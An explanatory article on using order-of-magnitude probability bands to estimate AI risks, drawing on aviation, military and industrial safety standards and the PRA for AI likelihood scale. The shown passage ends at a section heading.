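# Risk Bands and Order-of-Magnitude Estimates for AI Risk

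## What risk bands are and why AI assessors use them

A risk band is a range of probabilities with stated limits, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year", that an assessor gives instead of a single number. Aviation and military engineers sort failures into bands like this, and some assessors of artificial intelligence (AI) now do the same for harms such as an AI-assisted cyberattack or the loss of human control over an AI system. In many of these bands, the upper limit is ten times the lower. A band is more precise than calling a risk "low" and less precise than giving an exact percentage, both of which are more familiar practices.

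In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Assessors can put both in bands, but probability needs explaining first because people use the word to mean two different things.

### Probability, exposure and scale

A probability can be a frequency or a degree of belief. A frequency is the share of cases in which something happens over a long run. If 2 of every 1,000 hard drives of one type fail each year, the probability of failure is 0.2% a year. A degree of belief is how confident a person is, given the available evidence. A geologist who gives a volcano a 5% chance of erupting this decade is stating a degree of belief, because there is no long series of identical decades to count. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that long-run frequencies are often unavailable for AI, so modellers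 must start from experts' degrees of belief and revise them as evidence arrives.

In a survey from late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the panel's average probability of a catastrophe was 21.5% if no new safeguards came in. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The 95% interval around that average, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the survey measured the panel's mean opinion, not whether that opinion is right. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

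Every probability also needs an exposure unit, the thing it is counted per, such as a year, a flight hour, a model or a task. The survey's 21.5% is per five years, which would be about 4.7% a year if the risk were the same each year. IEC 31010, the international standard on risk assessment techniques, which Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021) reproduces unchanged, gives the example of a "5%" chance that a supplier fails to deliver. This is vague because it could refer to 5% of suppliers or 5% of projects, over any length of time. Units can also make a risk look larger or smaller than it is. US aviation rules allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which, as Henry Papadatos points out in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), equals one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane.

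An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are two orders of magnitude apart. On a logarithmic scale, each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 are equally spaced. Rare risks need such a scale because ordinary scales crowd them together. On a one-metre ruler marked from 0 to 100%, 1 in 1,000 is a millimetre from zero and 1 in 10,000 is a tenth of a millimetre from zero, too close to tell apart. On a logarithmic ruler, the gap between them is as wide as the gap between 1% and 10%. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) designed a logarithmic likelihood scale for AI systems in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. One of its bands runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

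### One risk, stated four ways

As an invented example, suppose an assessor studies the risk that attackers use a certain AI system to shut down a regional power grid. If she reports the risk as "low", readers can rank it below the risks she called "high", but they can do little else with the rating. Neither a shutdown next year nor thirty years without one would prove her wrong. A critic who puts the probability at 1 in 50 per year can't tell from the rating whether they disagree with her, because she may have meant 1 in 50 by "low".

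If she writes "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year", the critic can see that their estimates differ by a factor of at least 20, and the two can look for the assumption responsible. A regulator can also compare the band with the risk he tolerates. The whole band lies below a limit of 1 in 100 a year and above a limit of 1 in 100,000, but a limit of 1 in 2,000 falls inside it, in which case the band can't show whether the risk is acceptable. In principle, the band can also be checked against events. Across 1,000 similar grids, it implies an average of between 0.1 and 1 shutdowns a year, so ten in one year would be strong evidence against it unless they shared a single cause. With only one grid, the test would take longer than a human lifetime.

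"About 1 in 3,000 a year" is close to the middle of the same band on a logarithmic scale. (The exact middle is 1 in 3,162, the square root of 1,000 × 10,000.) A single number makes arithmetic easy. If a shutdown would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is roughly $3.3 million a year, which the grid's owner can compare with the price of a safeguard. The band gives only a range of $1 million to $10 million. But with a single number, the reader can't tell how wide a range "about" covers. It might mean 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 3,500, or anything from 1 in 300 to 1 in 30,000. A second assessor who writes "1 in 4,000" will seem to disagree, even though neither assessor has evidence that could distinguish the two figures. Stating a number more exactly than the evidence allows is called false precision.

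The most detailed answer is a probability distribution, which spreads the assessor's belief over all the values the yearly probability might have. For example, she might use a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 1 in 3,162, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. About 68% of her belief then lies inside the band, with 16% above 1 in 1,000 and 16% below 1 in 10,000. The average of this distribution is about 1 in 1,600, nearly twice the middle value, because the high possibilities raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. Someone calculating expected losses should use that average, which can't be worked out from the band or the single number alone. Readers can dispute the centre, width and shape separately, but they also have to take more on trust. The assessor has to justify the far ends of the curve, where she has the least evidence, and drawing a curve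 around a guess doesn't make the guess better supported.

### Qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative

Under IEC 31010, an assessment is qualitative if it uses descriptive or ranking scales, such as "low, medium, high". It is quantitative if it uses numerical scales with meaningful ratios, so that 2% is twice 1%. The standard's semi-quantitative methods fall between the two. An assessor may give a number for one part of the risk, usually the likelihood, and a rating for the other. Or she may divide the scale into discrete bands with numeric limits, often spaced logarithmically, or attach numbers to points on a scale defined only in words.

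Risk bands are semi-quantitative, as is the UK government's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues cite as an example. The register plots categories of impact against categories of likelihood to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

Some numerical scales do not measure probability. One AI provider's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by combining its likelihood, its severity and how easily people can detect or control it. A hazard that scores 32 is not necessarily half as likely as one that scores 64, and a reader cannot convert either score into a chance per year. According to the standard, assessors can compare any semi-quantitative result only with risks measured in the same way or with criteria in the same terms, and cannot add such results directly. Bands with printed edges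 are somewhat more useful than bare scores, because the edges are probabilities and assessors can do arithmetic with them.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, accepts all three formats. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* is for providers of the most advanced models. Under Measure 3.4 of that chapter, signatories "will estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk", and their estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". They may use a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. The measure gives three examples: a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a risk matrix entry that pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. The Code labels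 the last example quantitative, although IEC 31010 would class a scale of numeric bands as semi-quantitative. It is therefore better to check whether a banded estimate states the numeric limits of its bands than to rely on its label.

Papadatos considers the measure an advance because developers had typically compared a model's test results with capability thresholds without estimating the probability of actual harm. The Code separately requires developers to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities. But a developer could meet the measure's rule on format with the word "moderate". Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that developers lack specific guidance on presenting estimates in a way that shows the uncertainty but is still useful for decisions. The Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to start on 2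 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Why frontier AI resists exact numbers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The worst harms these systems could cause have little or no track record, and a few years without a catastrophe prove little about how likely one is. If a catastrophe has a fixed probability each year and four years pass without one, that record rules out, at 95% confidence, only annual probabilities above about 53%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take roughly 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

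Records of smaller incidents also have gaps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts, who worried that developers publicise successes more than failures and that reports often omit which AI tools or capabilities played a part. Common databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI contributed. As attackers come to use AI routinely, it also gets harder to learn how often they would have succeeded without it. Computer Weekly, summarising the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), likewise reports that malicious use is hard to assess because systematic data on how common and how severe it is are lacking.

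In the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, nuclear engineers estimated the probability of rare catastrophes by breaking an accident into smaller failures, giving each a probability and combining them. This method depends on being able to list in advance how the system can fail, and Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for general-purpose AI systems working in open-ended settings. An engineer can calculate a power network's failure rate from those of its generators, transformers and breakers, but Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a modern neural network cannot be broken down into components in this way, and that retraining or a new release can change its behaviour. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Last year's failure data may therefore not apply to the current system.

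Where historical data are too scarce to support a point probability, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating in coarse bands, for instance an order of magnitude wide. Waiting for better data is a poor option when the data would consist of catastrophes, and words alone are not an adequate substitute for numbers. Developers' safety frameworks use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (a real increase in an attacker's ability to do harm), and Jackson and colleagues object that no one can enforce such a phrase consistently without a number behind it. Arguments about whether AI systems will pursue their intended goals rely even more on words. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the vast majority of analyses of that question in safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) as qualitative.

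### Two rival claims about bands

Bands keep most of what makes numbers useful while showing how uncertain the estimates are. If the bands have numeric edges, assessors can place risks from different systems on one scale, and later evidence can show that an assessor chose the wrong band. Touzet and colleagues make a similar case for numbers in general, which analysts can split into factors, compare with incident data and forecasts, and give a level of confidence. Wisakanto and colleagues add the condition that assessors write down the evidence and assumptions behind each band. Readers need that record to find where a wrong estimate went wrong.

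Sceptics reply that a band can make a guess look like a measurement. Ziosi and colleagues warn that quantitative scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, and that simplified scores encourage people to stop asking questions too early. Touzet and colleagues, who favour numbers, concede that people give numerical indicators more weight than they deserve. Bands can also hide disagreement. Two experts who estimate a risk at 1 in 1,100 and 1 in 9,000 differ by a factor of about eight, but they would choose the same band. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further, arguing that people cannot conceive of all the events that matter with frontier AI, let alone give each a probability. If so, widening the bands would not help, because assessors would still leave out the events they had not thought of.

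The last objection is the hardest to answer, but it applies equally to "low" and to "1 in 3,000", so it is a reason to distrust any claim to have covered every risk, not a reason to prefer words. The other objections can be tested by checking whether separate assessors with the same evidence choose the same band, whether events occur about as often as the bands imply, and whether people who read a band make better decisions than those who read a word or a percentage.

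An assessor who works in bands first defines the event and its exposure unit, then builds the scale. She estimates the probability, assigns it to a band and combines it with the bands for related risks. She or a regulator can only then decide whether the result is within an agreed limit, test the estimate against what happens, and report it to people who did not help make it.

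## How aviation, military and industrial standards use order-of-magnitude categories

Engineers have sorted failures into probability bands since at least the 1960s, when British regulators used them in the safety standard for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Today's standards for weapons, aircraft and chemical plants differ in the width of their bands and in the unit of exposure over which they measure probability. In all of them, the band affects practical decisions, such as who must accept a risk or whether a design is safe enough to fly.

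### Military equipment: MIL-STD-882E

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012, with a change notice issued in September 2023), covers military equipment from design to disposal. Under the 2012 text, an assessor gives each hazard a probability level from A to F. The mandatory table defines the levels only in words, and an optional appendix adds example numbers.

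| Level | Meaning for a single item | Example probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent | Likely to occur often in its life | 1 in 10 or more |
| B, Probable | Will occur several times | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| C, Occasional | Likely to occur at some time | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| D, Remote | Unlikely, but possible | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 |
| E, Improbable | So unlikely that it may never occur | Less than 1 in a million |
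| F, Eliminated | Cannot occur | None |

Levels A, B and C each span one order of magnitude, while Remote spans three. Mishaps with probabilities of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 900,000 are therefore both Remote, although the first is 450 times as likely. Improbable has no lower limit. Level F is only for hazards that designers have removed altogether, so a hazard controlled by training, warning signs or protective equipment does not qualify.

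The Department of Defense generally prefers representative data on how often a mishap occurs, and tells assessors to use the verbal definitions when they have no such data. Each programme must write down any numeric definitions it uses. It may also choose its exposure unit, such as missile firings, flight hours, miles driven or the life of one item, and this choice can change the band. For example, a mishap that occurs on average once every 10,000 flight hours is Remote when measured per flight hour. Over an aircraft's life of 5,000 hours, the chance of at least one such mishap is about 39%, which is Frequent.

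The words and example numbers also don't agree for every exposure unit. A mishap that "will occur several times" in an item's life can't have a probability below 1 in 10 over that life, so the numbers for Probable make sense only for a shorter period, such as a mission or a year.

The assessor also picks one of four severity categories. The dollar thresholds between them are a factor of ten apart, at $100,000, $1 million and $10 million, and any mishap that could kill someone is Catastrophic. A grid then converts each pair of probability and severity into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. Grids like this have flaws, but this one has a useful safeguard. It rates a Catastrophic hazard at least Medium, even when its probability is Improbable. Before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk, a representative of the people who will use the equipment must formally agree.

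### Large aircraft

Aircraft designers first decide how bad a failure would be, and its severity sets the highest probability they may allow. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains this method in Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The method applies to failure conditions, meaning effects on the aircraft or its occupants, such as the loss of all braking, that one or more failures can cause.

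| Severity of the failure condition | Highest band allowed | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Probable | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Major: significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: much smaller margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million |
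| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less |

The first three bands are each two orders of magnitude wide, and the last has no lower limit. Failures with no effect on safety have no probability limit, and manufacturers don't have to calculate a probability for minor failures. *CS-25 Amendment 24*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), pairs major, hazardous and catastrophic failures with the same three terms. The FAA brought its scale closer to EASA's in August 2024 by adding the hazardous category to its own rule.

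All the band edges are qualified by the phrase "on the order of", which the circular defines numerically. A calculated probability may exceed the upper edge by a factor of two for a remote failure, and by a factor of three for an extremely remote or extremely improbable one. A result of 3 in a billion can therefore count as extremely improbable. The FAA allows this because data on component failures are rarely precise enough to justify an exact limit, but it still expects manufacturers to handle the uncertainty conservatively.

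### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit of one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹, per flight hour is the best-known number in aviation safety. EASA derives it in four steps:

1. Historically, operational and airframe-related causes produced about one serious accident per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. The aircraft's own systems caused about 10% of those accidents: 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷.
3. A new design should do no worse, so all of its catastrophic system failures together should cause at most one serious accident per ten million hours.
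4. Nobody can check that total until they have analysed every system on the aircraft. Regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The FAA traces the reasoning to the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on Concorde. The original Concorde standard set only the collective limit of 10⁻⁷. The British regulator divided that limit by 100 after finding that adding up every hazard was onerous and somewhat impractical.

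The inputs are rough. EASA's text describes the 100 failure conditions as "assumed, arbitrarily". *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the trade magazine Vertical, starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A 10% share of those would be 4 × 10⁻⁷, and according to the article, regulators set the target at 10⁻⁷ because they wanted an improvement. The accident rates in the two accounts differ fourfold, but both lead to 10⁻⁷.

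An error in the number of failure conditions would matter more. If an aircraft had 1,000 of them, all exactly at the limit, they would together cause one accident per million hours, which equals the historical rate from all the causes in step 1. Even with 100, the limit is less strict than it sounds. In a hypothetical fleet of 2,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours (120 million hours in all), a single failure condition at the limit would be expected to occur 0.12 times over the life of the fleet, which fits the name "extremely improbable", but 100 of them would be expected to cause 12 accidents.

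The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed under the whole method have had an acceptable safety record, but it does not treat the values as targets for the accident rate. A manufacturer also cannot satisfy the rule by calculation alone. No single failure, however improbable, may cause a catastrophe, and a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ doesn't count if experience shows that the failure can happen. EASA likewise does not normally accept some combinations of failures, such as two hydraulic systems failing, as extremely improbable, whatever their calculated probability.

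### Industrial plants: a power of ten for each safeguard

Chemical engineers often use a simpler method called layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often an event that could start an accident happens, then list the safeguards that could each stop the accident independently. They give each safeguard a whole-number power of ten based on how rarely it fails when needed.

For example, suppose the controller that regulates the level in a solvent tank fails about once in ten years, and the tank starts to overfill. A separate alarm alerts an operator, who fails to respond in time on 1 occasion in 10. An automatic shut-off valve with its own sensor then fails at most 1 time in 100. The tank therefore overflows about 10⁻¹ × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴ times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If the company tolerates one overflow in 100,000 years, this rate is ten times too high. The engineers could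 fit a shut-off system that fails at most 1 time in 1,000, or add another independent safeguard that fails at most 1 time in 10.

Analysts can do this on paper by adding exponents, and they round each safeguard's reliability down to a whole power of ten. They count a valve that fails 1 time in 50 as failing 1 time in 10, because it falls short of 1 in 100. Independence matters even more than rounding. If the alarm used the same level sensor as the controller, a broken sensor would disable both, so analysts would give the alarm no credit in that scenario.

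Engineers often specify automatic shut-offs under IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each spanning one order of magnitude.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for systems needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
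| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The standard has two columns because a shut-off valve can sit idle for years, while an electronic brake controller works all the time. The figures in each row differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year (8,760). The valve in the example would need to reach SIL 2 to guarantee its two powers of ten of risk reduction.

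### Why these bands work for hardware

Manufacturers can collect failure data on a valve, pump or relay because they make many copies of it, and customers run those copies for millions of hours in similar conditions. When a new aircraft system closely resembles an older one, the FAA may also accept the older system's service record as evidence, provided the manufacturer identifies the differences and explains why the record still applies.

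The standards fix the unit of exposure, and the aviation rules stop manufacturers from choosing one that makes a risk look smaller. Suppose a failure is dangerous only during landing and has a probability of 1 in 100 million per flight. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, it would appear to meet the limit of 1 in a billion per hour. For such a failure, the FAA has manufacturers divide the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight is, so this one exceeds the limit by a factor of ten.

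Engineers can also test redundant parts separately and multiply their failure probabilities. This lets them estimate rates as low as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which no test programme could show directly, since even a billion hours without a failure would not be enough. In one of the FAA's examples, a catastrophe requires two failures, one of which can stay hidden for many flights. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the hidden failure has already happened, and the other failure occurs once per million flight hours, the catastrophe has a rate of one in a billion per flight hour. Regular inspections can keep the chance of a hidden failure at 1 in 1,000. For example, if a backup part fails once per 100,000 hours and mechanics check it every 100 hours, the chance that it has failed since the last check is at most 100 ÷ 100,000, or 1 in 1,000.

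This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look separately for events that could disable several parts at once, such as a fire, a fluid leak or the same maintenance error made on each part.

When equipment fails in service, investigators find out why, and engineers can correct the risk band if it was wrong. The Department of Defense requires programme offices to give their hazard analyses to investigators of serious mishaps. If mishap reports show that a risk is higher than first estimated, someone with the right authority must formally accept the revised risk.

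Where these conditions are missing, regulators drop the probability requirement. The FAA exempts certain evacuation equipment from the bands because evacuations vary too much to calculate a probability, and requires specific design features or reliability demonstrations instead. It also considers mistakes by crew and mechanics infeasible to quantify. The manufacturer must show that the crew will notice a problem and can reasonably be expected to deal with it in time.

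### Why software gets levels of rigour

Unlike hardware, which wears out or breaks at unpredictable times, software fails because of design errors that are in every copy from the start. A program with such a bug fails whenever it receives an input that triggers the bug. Two identical computers running the same program will fail together on that input, so adding the second computer does not reduce the probability of such a failure by another power of ten. The Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine. Most software is written for one application, so engineers lack the kind of historical data they use to estimate hardware reliability.

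For software, MIL-STD-882E replaces probability with the degree of control the software has over dangerous equipment. The most demanding category is for autonomous software, which can cause a mishap before a person or another system can safely intervene. Lower categories cover software whose errors other safeguards can catch, software that only informs human decisions, and software with no effect on safety. A grid combines the category with the severity of the possible mishap to assign an index from 1 to 5. The index indicates how much checking the software needs and is not an estimate of risk.

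Autonomous software that could cause a catastrophe gets index 1. Its developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. Software with the same catastrophic severity gets index 3 if it only informs an operator's decisions, and its developers don't have to analyse the design and code. If developers skip any of the work for index 1, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as High, and the programme manager decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

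An appendix shows how assessors might then rate a defect that developers find. They count the independent interlocks or human actions that could still prevent the defect from causing a catastrophe. The risk is High if none remain, Serious if one remains, Medium if two remain and Low if three remain. The method resembles layer of protection analysis, but assessors don't assign a number to each safeguard.

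The FAA notes that engineers often cannot test a complex system exhaustively, because they cannot list all its possible states or because there would be too many tests. Manufacturers instead follow a documented process, which aviation regulators call development assurance, for setting requirements, checking that they are complete and correct, and verifying that the design meets them. The process is strictest at Level A, which applies to software whose failure could be catastrophic.

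People disagree about whether such a level can stand in for a probability. Airbus objected to a 2016 proposal to amend the European guidance, commenting that assigning a level is not a safety objective. EASA partially accepted the comment but maintained that, for errors made during development, "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the process, such as Level A. EASA's *ED Decision 2023/021/R* (2023) again listed the guidance on development assurance for amendment. The translation is a convention, because a strict process is a good reason to trust the code but does not show that the code fails less than once in a billion hours.

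IEC 61508 uses its four safety integrity levels (SILs) both to set numerical targets for random hardware failures and to determine which software development and testing techniques it recommends. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

Guidance on machine learning published in 2024 builds on the same approach. EASA's March 2024 concept paper proposes "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to training data and the training process. The FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance separates systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. A technical report by the standards bodies ISO and IEC sorts AI technologies by how far developers can apply existing safety standards to them.

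### Which of these conditions AI systems meet

A small image-recognition model that helps aircraft land can be fairly close to the hardware case, because its developers can freeze it after training, define the runways and weather it must handle, and count errors per landing. General-purpose frontier systems are much further from the hardware case.

Exposure units are the easiest condition to meet for AI, because developers can count prompts, tasks or hours of agent work. But the volumes are so large that harmful events can be frequent even when the risk per prompt falls in a low band. If a model answers 100 million prompts a day and gives dangerous help in 1 in 10 million, that happens ten times a day. Attackers also search for weaknesses, unlike the gusts an aircraft meets, and can try thousands of wordings until one works. The average over ordinary use may therefore be a poor guide to the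 risk from misuse.

No failure data exist for catastrophes. Developers can measure common errors on large sets of test prompts, but retraining can make those data out of date.

Developers do build in redundancy, and may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and monitor its outputs. They can test each safeguard, but a request disguised as harmless schoolwork might get past all three for the same reason. Until developers have measured how often the safeguards fail together, they have no basis for crediting each one with a separate power-of-ten reduction in risk. Incident investigation is also weak. Jackson and colleagues' workshop found that incident reports often omit which AI tools or capabilities played a part, which makes it hard to tell from an incident whether a risk band was wrong.

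Levels of rigour, the standards' own fallback, partly suit AI because they do not depend on the developer's estimate of how likely a failure is. An AI agent that controlled dangerous equipment with no time for anyone to intervene would get index 1 under MIL-STD-882E regardless of that estimate. But developers would struggle to do the work that index 1 requires, because a neural network's behaviour depends mainly on billions of numbers set during training, which engineers cannot review line by line as they review code.

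AI assessors can still copy the form of these scales, with stated boundaries between bands, a fixed unit of exposure and stricter limits for worse harms, but they lack comparable evidence for the lowest bands. An aircraft manufacturer estimates a one-in-a-billion chance of hardware failure by multiplying failure rates that it can check part by part. An assessor who gave the same figure for an AI catastrophe would be relying almost entirely on judgement, and would need bands no narrower than that judgement can support.

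## Building a probability scale for AI risks

An assessor who wants to rate an AI risk in bands first has to decide what event she is rating, what exposure she is counting, and where each band starts and stops. Wisakanto and colleagues made these choices for PRA for AI, a framework that adapts probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), long used in the nuclear industry, to general-purpose AI. Its scale has nine likelihood levels, labelled LL-0 to LL-8. LL-8 runs from 1 in 10 to certainty. Each level below it covers probabilities ten times smaller, down to LL-1, which runs from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million. LL-0 is for anything rarer than 1 in a trillion.

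These limits come from version 3 of the paper. The framework also exists as a spreadsheet workbook, and the project's website (*A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*) lists 0.9.1-alpha, released in November 2024, as its current version.

### Defining the event

The earlier example, a power grid shutdown caused by attackers using a certain AI system, is loosely defined. A year from now, two people could read the same news story and disagree about whether it had happened, because one would count a two-hour blackout in a single city and the other wouldn't. A tighter definition might be that a cyberattack cuts power to at least 100,000 customers for at least 24 hours, and that investigators find the attackers used the system to plan it or carry it out.

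The word "used" is still a problem because it covers attackers who asked the system to tidy up an email and would have succeeded anyway. Suppose attackers would shut down the grid once in 500 years without the system and once in 450 years with it, and that they all use it. The probability of a shutdown in which attackers used the system is 1 in 450 a year, or LL-6. The probability of a shutdown that the system made possible is the difference between the two rates, 1 in 4,500 a year, or LL-5. The second definition is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but investigators will find it much harder to apply.

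The definition should also include severity. Assessors using PRA for AI rate the likelihood of an outcome at a stated level of harm, such as 20 or more deaths, because a scenario that often causes small losses may rarely cause large ones. An easy way to test any definition is to write down ten borderline cases and have two colleagues separately mark which ones count. If they disagree on several, the wording needs more work.

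### Exposure unit and time span

Suppose one region has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a shutdown each year. If a country has 15 such regions with independent risks, its chance of at least one shutdown is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁵, or about 1 in 134 a year, and about 1 in 27 over five years. The same risk is therefore LL-5, LL-6 or LL-7, depending on the area and period it covers.

PRA for AI has assessors choose one time frame for the whole assessment, such as one year or five, and convert any estimates made for other periods. They also record the versions of the system they are rating, which can be a single build of one model or a whole product series, including unreleased versions. A shorter time frame is easier to defend, because a five-year estimate for an AI product line is mostly about models that don't exist yet.

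A rating also depends on assumptions about access and safeguards. If an assessor rates a model without direct internet access, her rating no longer applies once the developer connects it.

### Range and width

Every probability scale ends at certainty, but its designer has to choose the lower limit, which should be smaller than any probability that would change a decision. For an accident that would kill 1,000 people, 1 in 100 million a year means 0.00001 expected deaths a year, and hardly anyone would act differently if the true figure were lower. For an event that would kill all 8 billion people alive, the same probability means 80 expected deaths a year. The worst harms therefore need the longest scale, although there is the least evidence about them. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle to tell very low probabilities apart, and an assessor may have no real grounds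 for choosing LL-1 over LL-2.

Saeri and colleagues' panel put the five-year chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% on average. That falls in LL-8, the top band, which also includes 11% and 99%. If many estimates are likely to be this high, the designer should split that band.

The next choice is the width of each band. Narrow bands need finer judgement, and assessors with similar views will often choose different ones. Suppose two assessors' estimates differ by a fixed factor and are equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale. The chance that they choose the same band is 1 − log(factor between them) ÷ log(width of the band).

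| Width of each band | Bands needed from 1 in a million to certainty | Same band if estimates differ by a factor of 2 | Same band if estimates differ by a factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 13 | 37% | Never |
| Factor of 5 | 9 | 57% | 14% |
| Factor of 10 | 6 | 70% | 40% |

If competent assessors usually differ by a factor of four, their ratings on a scale of threefold bands will mostly differ in ways that neither could defend. But tenfold bands can hide real improvements, since a safeguard that halves a risk leaves it in the same band about 70% of the time. Threefold bands make sense when test data support most of the estimate, and tenfold bands when it rests mainly on judgement.

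Wisakanto and colleagues chose bands that each span a factor of ten. They argue that coarse bands make complicated estimates manageable, help different assessors rate different scenarios consistently, and avoid false precision about events that have never happened. They also use the width of the band to express uncertainty, so assessors don't have to estimate it separately for every rating. This is accurate only if the uncertainty is about a factor of ten. An assessor whose estimate ranges from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 would need three levels, because a single level would make her seem much more certain than she is.

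### What assessors must write down

Wisakanto and colleagues also criticise AI developers' safety frameworks for reducing complex risks to coarse categories. Their own levels are open to the same criticism, but they add numeric limits and a written record to support each rating.

For each scenario, the assessor records which feature of the AI system starts the chain of events and the main steps that follow. She gives her assumptions and the reasons for them, describes the quality and relevance of her evidence, and notes known uncertainties and possible biases. She must also say how much the result would change if a critical assumption were different.

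Suppose a red team (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) gets past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. The assessor should consider how closely the test conditions match her scenario and record the figure as partial evidence, rather than just enter 30% for that step. A reviewer can then tell whether an LL-5 came from several measured steps or from a hunch. Logging the evidence doesn't make a hunch more accurate, and Wisakanto and colleagues accept that another team might not reproduce the same ratings exactly.

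### Edges, the lowest band and zero

Each probability should fit exactly one band. In PRA for AI's table, 1 in 10 is both the bottom of LL-8 and the top of LL-7, and every boundary from there down to LL-1 has the same overlap. This matters because people tend to estimate rare risks in round numbers, which all sit on the boundaries here. A designer can add a rule that a value on a boundary goes into the higher band, or move the boundaries to 1 in 300, 1 in 3,000 and so on, so that "about 1 in 1,000" falls near the middle of a band.

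A gap between levels is worse than an overlap. LL-1 stops at 1 in 100 million and LL-0 starts at 1 in a trillion, so the four orders of magnitude between them have no level. One in a billion, the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure per flight hour, falls in this gap. An assessor with that estimate could round up to LL-1 and overstate the risk at least tenfold, or round down to LL-0 and understate it at least a thousandfold. For a global catastrophe, rounding down instead of up would change the framework's final risk score from 6 to 0 on a scale that ends at 9.

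LL-0 also groups extremely rare events with impossible ones. Its range includes rare events that could happen, but its two examples are a provably impossible event and a perpetual motion machine. The US military standard separates the two categories, with one level for improbable hazards and another for hazards that designers have eliminated.

An assessor can rarely justify rating an AI risk at or near zero. Suppose tests indicate that a model can't perform a step an attack requires, and she is 99.9% sure the tests are right. She estimates that the chance of the attack would be 1 in 100 a year if they are wrong. The overall chance is then at least 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000 a year. To reach LL-0, she would have to believe that the chance of the tests being wrong was no more than 1 in 10 billion. No current test of an AI model could justify that much confidence, because testers can fail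 to draw out an ability the model has.

A sounder design would define the lowest band as "below 1 in 100 million", with no floor, and keep "impossible" as a separate label for cases that logic or physics rules out. It would also include a "not assessed" label, so that nobody mistakes a blank for a low rating.

### Reference examples, and four that are wrong

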